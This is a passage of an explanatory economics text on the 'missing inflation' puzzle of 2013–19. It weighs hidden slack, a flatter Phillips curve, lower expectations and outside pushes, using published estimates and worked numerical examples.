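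She used the core inflation equation described earlier, in which one extra point of unemployment lowers core inflation by 0.08 points in the same quarter. A second equation adds the effects of food and energy prices to get headline inflation. She then simulated the equations from 1990, setting one driver at a time to zero. For slack, this means keeping unemployment at its natural rate throughout. The difference between actual and simulated inflation is the contribution of the driver set to zero.

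Each simulated quarter uses the simulated inflation figure for the quarter before, so the contribution of slack includes the lasting effects of earlier slack. In the worked model, the output gap is zero in 2017, but setting the gaps to zero in every year would still raise that year's forecast by 0.28 points. The gaps of 2014 to 2016 had lowered inflation, and half of each year's inflation carries over into the next. A calculation for 2017 alone would show no effect from slack.

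The Federal Reserve published the contributions behind Yellen's 2015 lecture. They are in percentage points, and the 2015 column relies on projections for the second half of that year:

| Contribution of | 2008–12 average | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | +0.07 | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.80 |
| Import prices | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.19 | −0.54 |
| Slack | −0.56 | −0.50 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
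| Other factors, including food | +0.11 | +0.25 | +0.04 | −0.13 |
| Total: headline PCE inflation minus 2% | −0.32 | −0.78 | −0.88 | −1.60 |

The drag on inflation from slack shrank by three-quarters between 2013 and 2015, as the Phillips curve implies it should in a recovery. But inflation fell further below 2% because oil became cheaper and the dollar strengthened.

Yellen acknowledged that the unemployment rate probably understated slack, but she calculated that another half point of slack would have made its contribution in 2015 only about 0.1 points larger. The weights on past inflation in the equation add up to 0.59, so a lasting point of slack eventually lowers inflation by 0.08 ÷ (1 − 0.59), or about 0.2 points, and half a point lowers it by about 0.1.

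Yellen measured expected inflation by professional forecasters' long-run forecasts, which stayed at about 2% throughout. If firms and workers expected less than that, the effect would appear under "other factors" rather than expected inflation.

In September 2017, Yellen (2017) repeated the exercise in *Inflation, Uncertainty, and Monetary Policy*. Slack now had a negligible effect, and the drag from energy, food and import prices was much smaller. Yet inflation was still below 2%, and the equation left an unusually large part of that year's shortfall unexplained. She thought this unexplained part would probably be temporary, because some of it came from one-off changes, such as a large fall in the price of telephone services, and because about 85% of any unexplained movement in her equation disappears within four quarters. The coefficients are consistent with this, since an unexplained fall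 of one point leaves inflation 0.36 points lower a quarter later and 0.16 points lower after a year.

But that calculation assumes that nothing else unexplained happens. If the equation omitted something that lowered inflation every quarter, a new shortfall would replace each old one as it faded. US inflation had still not settled at 2% by 2019, which suggests that Yellen was too optimistic, though the later shortfalls were small.

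Lansing (2026) also found that slack was not the main cause in the United States, using two sets of regressions. The first measured demand by the number of job vacancies relative to the number of unemployed people, and supply by an index of pressure on global supply chains. The second used the parts of PCE inflation that economists attribute to demand and to supply. In both, supply forces drove the low inflation of the decade after the 2007–09 recession.

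### The 550 Phillips curves

Yellen's results depend on one equation, and a different measure of slack or expectations might have changed them. Bobeica and Sokol dealt with this for the euro area by estimating 550 versions of the same basic equation, using data from 1995 to the third quarter of 2018. They used eleven measures of slack: four estimates of the output gap, four of the gap between unemployment and its natural rate, and three unemployment rates, one of which counts discouraged and involuntary part-time workers. They combined these with various surveys of expected inflation and measures of import and commodity prices.

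Slack had the expected effect in nearly all 550 equations and was statistically significant, so the Phillips curve still worked. In updated estimates, Koester and colleagues found a slope of 0.05 to 0.37 for measures based on unemployment and 0.05 to 0.24 for the output gap.

Bobeica and Sokol then applied Yellen's method to every equation and averaged the contributions. Slack was the largest drag on underlying inflation from 2013 to 2016, and its effect shrank as the economy recovered. Lower expected inflation was a mild drag from 2014 to mid-2017. Cheaper oil and other imports began to weigh on underlying inflation in 2015, but this effect had mostly faded by early 2018. Underlying inflation stayed low throughout 2018.

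The failure after mid-2017 is more serious because the equations' results were closer together. Before then, the equations gave widely different estimates of how much slack and expectations had contributed, so a sceptic could blame the unexplained part on a poor choice of measure. By 2018 nearly all of them gave small contributions for all three drivers, so choosing a different measure from the same list could not have closed the gap. All 550 equations share the same basic form, though, and could share the same fault.

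The exercise is also an easier test than the one forecasters faced. Bobeica and Sokol explain how far underlying inflation was from its average since 1999, which was about 1.4%. Explaining a fall from 1.4% to 1.0% accounts for less than half of the gap between 1.0% and 1.9%. Underlying inflation had averaged only 1.6% even before 2013, so a forecaster who expected 1.9% was expecting it to rise above its earlier average.

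Diev and colleagues, at the Banque de France, reached a similar result for headline inflation, which averaged 2.05% in 1999–2007 and 0.95% in 2013–19. They use a Phillips curve to attribute 0.3 to 0.4 points of this fall to slack, about 0.4 to oil and 0.05 to agricultural prices, which leaves 0.2 to 0.3 unexplained. The unexplained part has been largest since 2017. They also estimate that the ECB's asset purchases and negative interest rates raised inflation by about 0.25 points a year, so without these policies slack and commodity prices would have lowered it by more. Their equation has no term for expected inflation, so a fall in expectations would end up in the unexplained part.

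### Comparing the candidates in the worked model

The worked model has no assumptions about oil or exchange rates, so its errors correspond to the part of the ECB's errors that such assumptions don't explain. When the model starts each year from actual inflation, its errors from 2014 to 2018 average −0.26, close to the ECB's −0.2, and they also grow over time.

Take 2017, when the measured output gap is zero. With inflation of 1.0% the year before, the model forecasts 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.45. To bring this down to 1.0, something has to remove 0.45 points. There are three ways to do it with a single change:

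- The true output gap is −2.25 instead of zero, since 0.2 × (−2.25) = −0.45.
- Expected inflation is 1.0% instead of 1.9%, since 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.45.
- Something outside the equation, such as foreign competition or shrinking profit margins, lowers inflation by 0.45 points a year.

The same calculation for the other years shows what each explanation has to achieve over time. Each of the last three columns gives the value that would make the forecast exactly 1.0% if nothing else changed:

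| Year | Measured output gap | True output gap needed | Expected inflation needed | Outside push needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | −3 | −2.50 | 2.1% | +0.10 |
| 2015 | −2 | −2.25 | 1.8% | −0.05 |
| 2016 | −1 | −2.25 | 1.4% | −0.25 |
| 2017 | 0 | −2.25 | 1.0% | −0.45 |
| 2018 | +1 | −2.25 | 0.6% | −0.65 |

None of the three causes can believably explain all of the errors alone. If hidden slack were the only cause, the true output gap would not have narrowed at all after 2015, despite the measured recovery. If expectations were the only cause, people would have cut their long-run inflation expectations by about 0.4 points every year until they expected almost no inflation. If an outside push were the only cause, it would have had to grow stronger each year.

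A flatter Phillips curve doesn't explain the 2017 error, because the slope multiplies an output gap of zero. Even a slope of zero would lower the 2018 forecast only from 1.65 to 1.45, and it would raise the 2014 forecast, which was nearly right, from 0.90 to 1.50. A flatter curve would also make hidden slack a weaker explanation. With a slope of 0.05, explaining the 2017 error would require a true output gap of −9, which is worse than in a deep recession.

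Mismeasurement would have to be large as well. If firms and workers respond to true inflation, it would have settled at 1.9%, and the index would have to understate it by 0.9 points. If they respond to the published index, an understatement of 0.45 points is enough, because each year's low figure would also hold down the next year's price and wage increases.

Three smaller changes can together explain the forecast error. A true gap of −1 removes 0.20 points, expected inflation of 1.6% removes 0.15, and an outside push of −0.10 removes the rest. Each change is small enough to overlook in its own data. The same combination also explains the 2018 error if the true gap stays at −1 while the measured gap rises to +1.

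Many other mixtures would fit equally well, so inflation data alone can't tell them apart. But each candidate should leave some other trace:

| Candidate | What else the data should show |
|---|---|
| Hidden slack | Employment keeps rising without faster pay growth, firms still find workers easily, and statisticians later revise potential output upwards |
| Flatter Phillips curve | Inflation responds less to slack in slumps as well as in booms, so forecasts made in recessions are too low |
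| Lower expected inflation | Long-run expectations fall in surveys and financial markets, and inflation settles at a lower rate after temporary shocks fade |
| Push from abroad or from firms' pricing | Import prices or profit margins fall relative to costs, and they keep falling, since a single drop lowers inflation only for a while |
| Mismeasurement | Other price indices rise faster than the official one, and a change in statistical methods alters the inflation rate |

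The errors in the ECB's employment forecasts match the first row best. Its wage forecast errors are less decisive, because lower expected inflation would also slow pay growth.

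## Checking the measure of slack

The worked model's 2017 forecast would have been right if the true output gap had been −2.25 instead of zero. No official record shows which figure is correct, because the output gap can't be observed. Statisticians measure GDP, but economists have to estimate potential output, the amount the economy could produce with normal use of its workers and machines. Statisticians also measure unemployment through surveys, but the natural rate of unemployment is an estimate.

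### Why the estimates keep changing

Suppose GDP grows by 2% a year and then stalls for two years. If potential output kept growing at 2%, the output gap is now about −4%. If potential output stalled too, the gap is zero. GDP is the same either way, and it may take years of later data to tell the two cases apart.

The European Commission and the International Monetary Fund start with a production function, which calculates potential output from the available labour, capital and productivity. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani, 2025) explains that these models also link the output gap to unemployment and inflation, so low inflation is itself a sign of a negative gap. Other economists use statistical methods to separate a slow trend in output from the business cycle.

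Early estimates of the output gap are often badly wrong. Orphanides and van Norden showed in 2002 that later revisions could be as large as the gaps themselves. Marcellino and Musso (2010) tested real-time estimates of the euro area gap and found that they did not help forecast inflation at any horizon from one quarter to three years.

### The natural rate in the United States

Federal Reserve policymakers publish the unemployment rate they expect in the longer run, once shocks have faded, which is the closest thing to an official natural rate. In *Part 4* (2012), the projections chapter of a Federal Reserve report to Congress, most of them put this rate between 5.2% and 6.0%. Unemployment was 8.7% at the end of 2011, and most expected it to take five or six years to fall to the longer-run rate.

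Their statement of goals from the same meeting, which the law firm Colodny Fass reprinted, noted that these estimates were substantially higher than several years earlier. The median estimate then fell to 4.5% by September 2018, according to Yardeni Research (2018), and to 4.1% by December 2019, according to BBVA Research (2019). By then policymakers put 2019 unemployment at 3.6% and core inflation at 1.6%.

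Yellen's equation, in which a lasting point of slack moves core inflation by about 0.2 points, shows what the revision does to a forecast. The table takes unemployment of 3.6% and expected inflation of 2%, and gives the rate at which core inflation would settle under each estimate:

| Date of estimate | Longer-run unemployment rate | Unemployment below it by | Core inflation settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
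| January 2012 | 5.6% (middle of 5.2% to 6.0%) | 2.0 points | 2.4% |
| September 2018 | 4.5% | 0.9 points | 2.2% |
| December 2019 | 4.1% | 0.5 points | 2.1% |

A forecaster who had kept the 2012 estimate of the natural rate would have expected inflation of 2.4%. The revised estimate lowers that forecast by about 0.3 points but still leaves it half a point above actual inflation, so the revision explains less than half of the error.

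The revision is also weaker evidence than it looks, because policymakers probably lowered their estimates of the natural rate largely in response to unemployment falling without raising inflation. If so, the lower estimates partly reflect the missing inflation and don't explain it independently.

If the natural rate had been 4.1% all along, slack at the end of 2011 would have been 4.6 points, not 3.1. The equation would then have predicted even lower inflation during the slump, when inflation was already higher than Phillips curves implied. To fit both periods, the natural rate would need to have risen after the crisis and fallen later. That is possible, since people who lose their jobs in a slump may take years to become employable again, but it gives the forecaster another unobserved variable to adjust.

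### Other ways to count spare workers

The ordinary unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A broader measure, U6, also counts discouraged workers, who have stopped looking, and part-time workers who can't find full-time work. After the sovereign debt crisis, it was reasonable to think that the euro area had many of both. Economists have likewise suggested that involuntary part-time workers helped keep pay growth low in Japan despite very low unemployment.

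A broader measure of unemployment such as U6 can reduce the overprediction only if it falls more slowly than the ordinary rate in the recovery. If U6 were always six points higher, the constant in the equation would absorb the difference and the forecasts would be the same. Bobeica and Sokol found that equations with U6 still overpredicted underlying inflation at the end of their sample. Koester and colleagues report that most indicators of spare labour and capacity showed very little slack by the end of 2019.

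Other economists prefer a narrower measure. Robert Gordon, and later Ball and Mazumder, argued that inflation depends on short-term unemployment, which in the United States usually means people out of work for less than 27 weeks. Employers may see people who have been unemployed for longer as poor substitutes for their current staff, in which case long-term unemployment would do little to hold down pay.

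Measuring slack by short-term unemployment helps explain the missing disinflation, because long-term unemployment soared after the financial crisis. If the long-term unemployed put little pressure on wages, effective slack was smaller than total unemployment suggested, and there was less downward pressure on inflation. But the same adjustment makes the missing inflation harder to explain. Suppose half of the worked model's output gap of −3 in 2014 came from people who no longer affected wages. With a gap of −1.5, the forecast rises from 0.90 to 1.20, and a small underprediction becomes an overprediction. Short-term unemployment can also return to normal during a recovery while many people are still out of work, so it would signal rising inflation sooner than the total rate.

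Employment and participation rates take account of people outside the labour force. Suppose that, of 100 adults, 60 work, 6 are looking for work and 34 do neither. If firms create six jobs and fill them all from the unemployed, nobody is left looking for work. If three of the new workers come from the other 34 instead, three people are still unemployed and firms still have applicants to choose from. In that case, the economy had more spare labour than the unemployment rate showed.

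Something like this happened in the euro area, where Koester and colleagues point to increased migration and to more older people and women in the labour market. But most of the jobs that ECB staff failed to foresee went to unemployed people, not new entrants. An employment rate also has no obvious normal level. If people retire later, the rate can rise far above its old average without a shortage of workers, so economists still have to estimate a trend.

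### The Jarociński-Lenza output gap

The main evidence for hidden slack in the euro area comes from a statistical model that Marek Jarociński and Michele Lenza built at the ECB and described in *How big is the output gap in the euro area?* (2015). The model combines seven measures of activity: GDP, private investment, exports, imports, unemployment, consumer confidence and the share of industrial capacity in use. It also includes core inflation, which here excludes energy and unprocessed food, and private economists' inflation forecasts for six to ten years ahead.

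The model consists of four kinds of equation:

- GDP = its trend + output gap
- each other activity series = its own trend + its response to the output gap + noise
- core inflation = trend inflation + *a* × last quarter's output gap + noise
- long-run expected inflation = trend inflation + constant + noise

A single common cycle thus drives all the series. Investment might respond to it strongly and unemployment with a delay, but when most of the series are weak relative to their trends, the estimated cycle is low. The first equation defines the cycle as the deviation of GDP from its trend, so it is an output gap measured as a percentage of GDP. Using several series makes the estimate less dependent on errors in any one of them.

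The result depends on how much the trends can change. If long-run growth is fixed, several years of weak GDP imply a large output gap, but if it can drift, the trend follows GDP down and the gap stays small. Jarociński and Lenza estimated seven versions that differed in their trends, the number of activity series, and whether they used the long-run inflation forecasts. The versions agreed on when the economy peaked and bottomed out, but their output gaps for 2014 ranged from above −2% to below −6%.

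To choose among them, Jarociński and Lenza tested how well each version forecast core inflation a year ahead. They went back to the data that the ECB had in each of 55 quarters from 2001 to 2014, re-estimated every version on those data alone, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The last column gives the average squared error relative to that of a simple benchmark, so a lower number is better:

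| Version | Activity series | Uses long-run inflation forecasts | Long-run growth | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GDP only | No | Fixed | 0.73 |
| 2 | GDP only | Yes | Fixed | 0.76 |
| 3 | All seven | No | Fixed | 0.66 |
| 4 | All seven | Yes | Fixed | 0.42 |
| 5 | All seven | Yes | Fixed, and unemployment, confidence and capacity use return to constant averages | 0.44 |
| 6 | All seven | Yes | Can drift | 0.81 |
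| 7 | All seven | Yes | Can drift, and the level of the trend can also jump | 0.65 |

Version 4 performed best. *How large is the output gap in the euro area*, a summary for general readers by Jarocinski and Lenza, puts that version's average output gap for 2014 and 2015 at about −6%, against −2% to −3% in official estimates. The official estimates fall between those from versions 6 and 7. Version 6 kept overpredicting inflation after 2012, as the official forecasters did.

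When Koester and colleagues extended the comparison to the end of 2019, the Jarociński-Lenza gap still showed much more slack over the low-inflation years than the Commission's, which closed in 2017. They mention the euro area's growing current account surplus as a sign that slack may have lasted beyond 2017. An economy with weak demand at home buys less from abroad, although cheaper oil also reduces its import bill.

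### Is the argument circular?

It is circular to infer slack from low inflation and then use that slack to explain the low inflation. The Jarociński-Lenza output gap is open to this objection because inflation is one of the series used to estimate it, and because the preferred version is chosen by how well it forecasts inflation.

Their defence is the real-time test. A model that only adjusts the gap to fit past inflation gains no advantage in forecasting future inflation. Versions 4 and 6 used the same inflation and activity data and differed only in how far the trends could bend, yet version 4's squared errors were about half as large as version 6's. An earlier draft, *Output gap and inflation forecasts in a Bayesian dynamic factor model* (Jarociński and Lenza, 2015), also tested forecasts two years ahead. Version 4 had a relative error of 0.73, compared with 0.97 for a version like 6.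 Version 4's estimates of the gap also changed much less as new data arrived than those of the versions based on GDP alone, so it partly avoids the problem that Orphanides and van Norden found.

This answers the simplest form of the objection, but three weaknesses remain. First, inflation moves slowly, so a model that estimates a larger gap when inflation is low will forecast more low inflation, and will often be right whatever the cause. Second, the test ended in 2015, so it covered less than three years of missing inflation and none of 2017–19, when slack was supposed to have disappeared. Third, a gap that forecasts well need not measure domestic slack. Koester and colleagues suggest that it may pick up global influences, because exports and imports are among the seven activity series used to estimate it.

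The treatment of trend inflation matters most. Version 4 ties trend inflation to economists' long-run forecasts, so it can't fall far unless those forecasts do. If firms and workers came to expect lower inflation than economists did, the difference would have to show up elsewhere in the model, most likely in the output gap.

A flatter slope also requires a larger gap to explain the same forecast error. In the worked model, a gap of −6 in 2014 would lower the forecast to 0.30 with a slope of 0.2, which is far too low, but to 1.0 with a slope of about 0.08. With that flatter slope, explaining the 2017 error takes a gap of −5.4, which would mean that three years of recovery had used up almost none of the slack.

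### A larger model with the opposite answer

Barigozzi and colleagues estimated the output gap using 118 euro area series from 2001 to 2024, including prices, wages, credit and house prices. They didn't require the gap to be related to inflation or unemployment, so their estimate avoids most of the circularity. It matches the European Commission's and the IMF's estimates until the sovereign debt crisis, then shows a much tighter economy, with output about 2% above potential from 2017 until the pandemic.

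They estimate that potential output growth slowed from 2.1% in 2008 to 1.6% just before the pandemic, and that trend inflation fell from 2% to about 1% by 2016 and stayed there. On this account, core inflation was low because its trend had fallen, and slack did not contribute after 2016. Using their 2017 gap of +2 in the worked model would raise its forecast from 1.45 to 1.85, so a fall in the trend would have to explain a larger error.

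The two models estimate different output gaps mainly because they allow different things to change. Barigozzi and colleagues let both long-run growth and trend inflation drift, so weak growth can lower potential output and low inflation can lower the trend. Jarociński and Lenza's preferred version fixes long-run growth and ties trend inflation to forecasts, so weak growth and low inflation both have to show up in the output gap.

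Forecasting doesn't settle the matter. Barigozzi and colleagues compared their gap with eight statistical alternatives for 2015–19. It forecast headline inflation better than all eight, with typical errors 1% to 10% smaller. For core inflation it did better than most, but one alternative matched it and another did slightly better. They did not include the Jarociński-Lenza gap or the official ones, so this test doesn't compare the two rival accounts. Their finding does show that a large set of activity data, on its own, gives no sign of hidden slack in 2017–19.

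### Revisions and wages

If forecasters had underestimated slack at the time, later estimates based on better data should show more of it. Koester and colleagues checked this by comparing the Commission's output gaps as first published with its estimates of autumn 2020. The later estimates showed less slack, especially from 2016. The Commission had raised its estimates of potential output, as the hidden slack explanation predicts, but statisticians had raised GDP by more. Suppose economists first put both GDP and potential output at 100, then raise potential output to 101 and GDP to 101.5. They would now estimate that the economy had been about 0.5% above its potential instead of level with it.

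This counts against the idea that poor early data misled forecasters. It is weaker evidence against a fault in the Commission's method, since that method would have produced the same error again in 2020.

Wages provide a better test because spare workers should hold down pay before they hold down prices. Koester and colleagues estimated many versions of a wage Phillips curve, which relates wage growth to slack and other drivers, much as Bobeica and Sokol did for prices. For several years wages grew more slowly than the equations implied, which fits the ECB staff's overprediction of wages and the idea of hidden slack in the labour market. But in 2017 and 2018 the wage errors shrank even with conventional measures of slack, while the price equations kept overpredicting inflation.

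If many spare workers had still been available in those two years, wage growth should have stayed below the equations' predictions too. Koester and colleagues conclude that the missing inflation of the later years arose mainly in how firms set prices. They still list underestimated slack among the likely explanations for 2017–19, and in their simulations extra slack slows the rise in inflation. Hidden slack could therefore have had this effect, but the wage equations suggest that there was little of it in the labour market by then.

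Hidden slack is therefore most plausible in the years when the forecast errors are small. Suppose the true output gap was one percentage point lower than measured from 2014 to 2016, and the worked model starts each year from actual inflation. Inflation was 1.0 percent in all three years. The forecast for 2016 improves from 1.25 to 1.05 percent, but the forecasts for 2014 and 2015 get worse, falling from 0.90 to 0.70 percent and from 1.05 to 0.85 percent. The large errors come in 2017 and 2018, when any hidden spare capacity would have to be mostly in firms' plants and offices since, judging by the wage data, there was little among workers.

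## Checking whether inflation responds less to slack

By 2017 the recovery had used up most of the euro area's spare labour, but inflation stayed low. One possible reason is that inflation had become less responsive to slack, which economists call a flatter Phillips curve. Some had declared the curve dead. Gordon (2013), in *The Phillips Curve is Alive and Well*, attributed that verdict partly to equations that kept predicting deflation after 2008 when none came.

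The evidence for flattening comes mostly from American data. James Stock and Mark Watson related the yearly change in inflation to the gap between unemployment and its natural rate. Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, report that the slope of this relationship fell from 0.67 in 1960–83 to 0.03 between 2000 and early 2019. In the earlier period, inflation fell by about two-thirds of a point in a year when unemployment was one point above its natural rate, while in the later period it hardly moved. Hooper, Mishkin and Sufi (2019), in *Prospects for Inflation in a High Pressure Economy*, estimated a fuller equation over successive 20-year windows and also found that the slope declined steeply and has been much closer to zero since the early 2000s.

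VoxEU's *Phillips curve dead or alive* explains that a flat curve allowed the Federal Reserve to support employment more aggressively, because low unemployment was less likely to set off inflation.

### What a flat curve can explain

The slope multiplies the output gap, so it stops mattering when the gap closes. The table shows the worked model's forecasts for three slopes. As in the first section, inflation starts at 1.1% in 2013, expected inflation stays at 1.9%, and each forecast builds on the one before.

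| Slope | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.94 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Actual (rounded) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The three forecasts differ by more than a percentage point in 2014 but by only 0.11 points in 2018. With the flattest curve, inflation rises slowly and smoothly to 1.9% because nothing keeps it below the rate people expect. A flat curve therefore can't keep inflation at 1% once the slack has gone.

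A flat curve explains why inflation doesn't rise above the anchor in a boom, but not why it stays below. In 2019, American unemployment was about half a point below the rate that policymakers thought normal in the longer run. With a slope of 0.67 on the yearly change in inflation, that gap would have added about a third of a point to inflation every year, while a slope of 0.03 would have added almost nothing. But even with the flatter slope, inflation would have been at the 2% anchor, and core inflation was 1.6%.

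A flatter slope can also prolong a shortfall that has another cause. Suppose expected inflation in the worked model had fallen to 1.0%. Because half of each year's inflation carries over into the next, inflation would settle at 1.0% plus 0.4 times the output gap. To hold inflation at 1.9%, the central bank would have to keep output 2.25% above potential indefinitely. With a slope of 0.05, it would have to keep output 9% above potential, which no central bank could do.

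Hooper and his co-authors point to another change that looks like flattening. Inflation has become less persistent, meaning that less of one period's inflation carries over into the next. In the worked model, a lasting point of slack eventually lowers inflation by 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 points. If the weight on past inflation fell to 0.2 and the weight on expected inflation rose to 0.8, the same slack would lower inflation by only 0.25 points, even though firms would respond to slack exactly as before.

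### Why plotting inflation against unemployment misleads

Bobeica and Sokol plotted euro area underlying inflation against unemployment before and after the financial crisis, and the line through the later points was flatter. They caution against concluding much from this, because changes in import costs and expected inflation shift the whole curve, which can flatten the fitted line even if the curve's slope stays the same.

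Central banks distort the picture too. McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), in *Optimal inflation and the identification of the Phillips curve*, argue that a competent central bank will hide the Phillips curve from anyone who looks for it in national data. Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Let past and expected inflation both stay at 1.9%, so that the worked model becomes:

inflation = 1.9 + 0.2 × output gap + cost shock

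A cost shock is a change in inflation that doesn't come from demand, such as one caused by a jump in oil prices. Suppose that without central bank action, demand would push the output gap to +2 in each of two years and to −2 in each of two others. The central bank cancels these swings. It also lowers output by half a point when a cost shock pushes inflation up, and raises output by half a point when one pushes inflation down.

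| Year | Cost shock | Gap, no policy | Inflation, no policy | Gap, with policy | Inflation, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −2 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −0.2 | +2 | 2.1 | +0.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −2 | 1.3 | +0.5 | 1.8 |

Without policy, inflation averages 2.3% in the two booms and 1.5% in the two slumps. That 0.8-point difference over a four-point change in the gap gives the correct slope of 0.2. With policy, inflation is higher when output is weaker, and the estimated slope is −0.2. An economist who saw only the last two columns would conclude that the Phillips curve had vanished or reversed, although firms set prices the same way in both cases. If the central bank had cancelled the demand swings and ignored the cost shocks, the gap would have been zero every year and the slope could not have been estimated.

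As central banks get better at offsetting changes in demand, the estimated slope of the Phillips curve in national data falls. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, treats this as a main reason why economists have long disagreed about the curve. The argument fits the United States before 2008 better than the euro area after 2012. The ECB's interest rate was near the effective lower bound, so it could not offset weak demand, and both the slump and the recovery appear in the data.

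Changes in expected inflation cause a different error. In the early 1980s the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised interest rates sharply, unemployment rose and inflation fell steeply, which looks like a steep Phillips curve. But long-run expected inflation also fell by about 4 percentage points between 1981 and 1986, and Hazell and colleagues calculate that this accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in core inflation. A regression that doesn't fully account for expectations will overstate how much of the fall came from unemployment, and the curve will then seem to flatten once expectations stabilize.

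Economists can add survey measures of expected inflation to the regression, but the results depend heavily on which series and years they choose. A 2014 review by Mavroeidis, Plagborg-Møller and Stock found that reasonable choices gave estimated slopes centred roughly on zero, so about half had the wrong sign.

### Comparing American states

Regional data avoid much of this trouble. In an example by Nakamura (2022), one of Hazell's co-authors, Texas goes into recession and Illinois doesn't. The Federal Reserve sets a single interest rate for both, so it can't cut rates only in Texas to offset the slump there. Both states also have the same central bank, so a change in beliefs about its long-run aims should affect prices in both.

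Suppose unemployment rises by two points in Texas and stays the same in Illinois, while inflation falls by 0.7 points in Texas and 0.5 in Illinois. The half-point fall common to both states could come from monetary policy, expectations or oil. The estimate therefore uses only the extra 0.2-point fall in Texas, which, divided by the two-point rise in unemployment, gives a slope of 0.1.

Hazell and colleagues did this for many states at once, using price records that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had collected since 1978. They looked only at goods and services that people buy locally, such as restaurant meals. Firms tend to set the prices of traded goods nationally, so those prices would barely respond to local unemployment however steep the national curve was. Their simpler equation reads:

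local inflation = state effect + quarter effect − *ψ* × unemployment a year earlier − *δ* × relative price of local goods + residual

The state effect removes permanent differences between states, and the quarter effect removes whatever hits all states at the same time. *ψ* is the slope. A local supply problem could still raise both unemployment and prices, so they also ran a version that uses only changes in demand from outside the state, measured by how fast each state's industries were growing in the rest of the country. For example, an oil boom raises incomes in Texas, and therefore demand for restaurant meals there, without making the meals harder to supply.

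| Version | *ψ*, 1978–90 | *ψ*, 1991–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| No quarter effects | 0.449 | 0.009 |
| With quarter effects | 0.198 | 0.090 |
| With quarter effects and outside demand only | 0.422 | 0.332 |

Without quarter effects, which account for changes common to all states, the estimated slope shrinks to a fiftieth of its earlier size. The slope falls by only about half or less once they are included, and that drop is not statistically significant. Most of the apparent flattening therefore came from something common to all states, which Hazell's team think was the anchoring of expectations. Some real flattening is plausible, since American firms now change their prices about 40% less often than in the early 1980s.

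To get a national slope, they had to add rents, which make up 42% of the core consumer price index and respond about four times as strongly to unemployment as other local prices. They also had to allow for firms looking ahead, since a firm that expects high unemployment to last will hold its prices down by more. Their calculation is:

4 × (0.58 × 0.0062 + 0.42 × 0.0243) × 6.16 = 0.34

The two small numbers are the effects of one point of unemployment in a single quarter on quarterly inflation, first for local prices other than rents and then for rents. Multiplying by 6.16 converts today's unemployment into the total that firms can expect over the following years, and multiplying by 4 converts quarterly inflation into a yearly rate. An extra point of unemployment therefore lowers yearly core inflation by about 0.34 points relative to the rate people expect in the long run.

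With that slope, Hazell and colleagues find essentially no missing inflation in the United States in the late 2010s. Unemployment half a point below its natural rate should have raised inflation by less than 0.2 points, so the small actual rise was about right. But their test compares the size of the swings in actual and predicted inflation around long-run expectations. A steady shortfall of 0.3 points over a decade would not change the size of those swings, so the test could fail to detect it. The result is evidence against the claim that low unemployment should have raised inflation sharply, but it is less useful for explaining why inflation stayed below 2%.

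The estimate is also uncertain. The 0.090 for the later period has a standard error of 0.057, and Vansteenberghe stresses that a regional slope can be converted into a national one only if the model linking them is right. The figure also does not apply directly to the euro area. Without rents, the same formula gives only 0.15, and the HICP gives housing much less weight because it excludes the cost of owner-occupied housing.

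Hooper and colleagues also used data for states and metropolitan areas. They found that since the 1980s national price inflation has responded little to unemployment, but regional inflation has responded significantly, and more strongly when labour markets are tight. National wage growth also kept much of its earlier response. They think national price data can't reveal the steep part of the Phillips curve because unemployment was rarely far below its natural rate in those decades. On this view, low unemployment could make national inflation respond strongly again. That would make the low inflation of 2018 and 2019 more puzzling, because unemployment was then in the range where prices should have responded most.

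### The case for a flatter American curve

The strongest evidence that the curve did flatten comes from *What's Up with the Phillips Curve?* (2020), by Marco Del Negro, Michele Lenza, Giorgio Primiceri and Andrea Tambalotti. They used national data, but dealt with the central bank problem by using a VAR to trace the effects of specific shocks. One was a rise in the excess bond premium, the part of companies' borrowing costs that default risk doesn't explain. Such a rise reduces demand and has no obvious direct effect on prices.

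They compared how the economy responded before and after 1990. Unemployment and output reacted about as strongly in the later period, but inflation barely moved. If better monetary policy were the whole explanation, output and unemployment should have become steadier too. They concluded that a flatter Phillips curve was the main cause and that policy played a smaller part. A structural model estimated on the same economy supported this conclusion.

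Their disagreement with Hazell and colleagues is about the years before 1990. Both find that inflation has responded weakly to unemployment since then, which matters more for the forecasts of 2013–19. Yellen estimated her equation on data from 1990 to 2014, and Bobeica and Sokol used data starting in 1995, so their estimates already reflected this weak response. The curve would have had to change again after 2012 to explain why such equations overpredicted inflation.

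### Did the euro area curve steepen?

Marianna Riggi and Fabrizio Venditti of the Bank of Italy argued in 2015 that euro area inflation had become more, not less, sensitive to the output gap, which would explain its unexpected fall in 2013–14. Bobeica and Sokol mention one possible reason, that labour and product market reforms in some countries may have made wages and prices easier to change.

A steeper curve has the opposite problem to a flat one. It could explain why inflation was lower than forecast in the slump, but it implies that inflation should have been higher than forecast in the recovery. In the worked model, a slope of 0.4 gives very low inflation in 2014 and 2015. Inflation then rises by 0.4 points in 2016, 0.6 in 2017 and 0.7 in 2018, when it reaches 2.0%.

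It is also hard to tell a steeper curve from hidden slack while the economy is weak, because inflation depends on the product of the slope and the gap. A slope of 0.4 with a gap of −3 and a slope of 0.2 with a gap of −6 both lower inflation by 1.2 points. The two explanations predict different inflation only once the measured gap closes. Inflation would then return to its anchor if the curve had steepened, but would stay low, as it did, if there was still slack that the official estimates missed.

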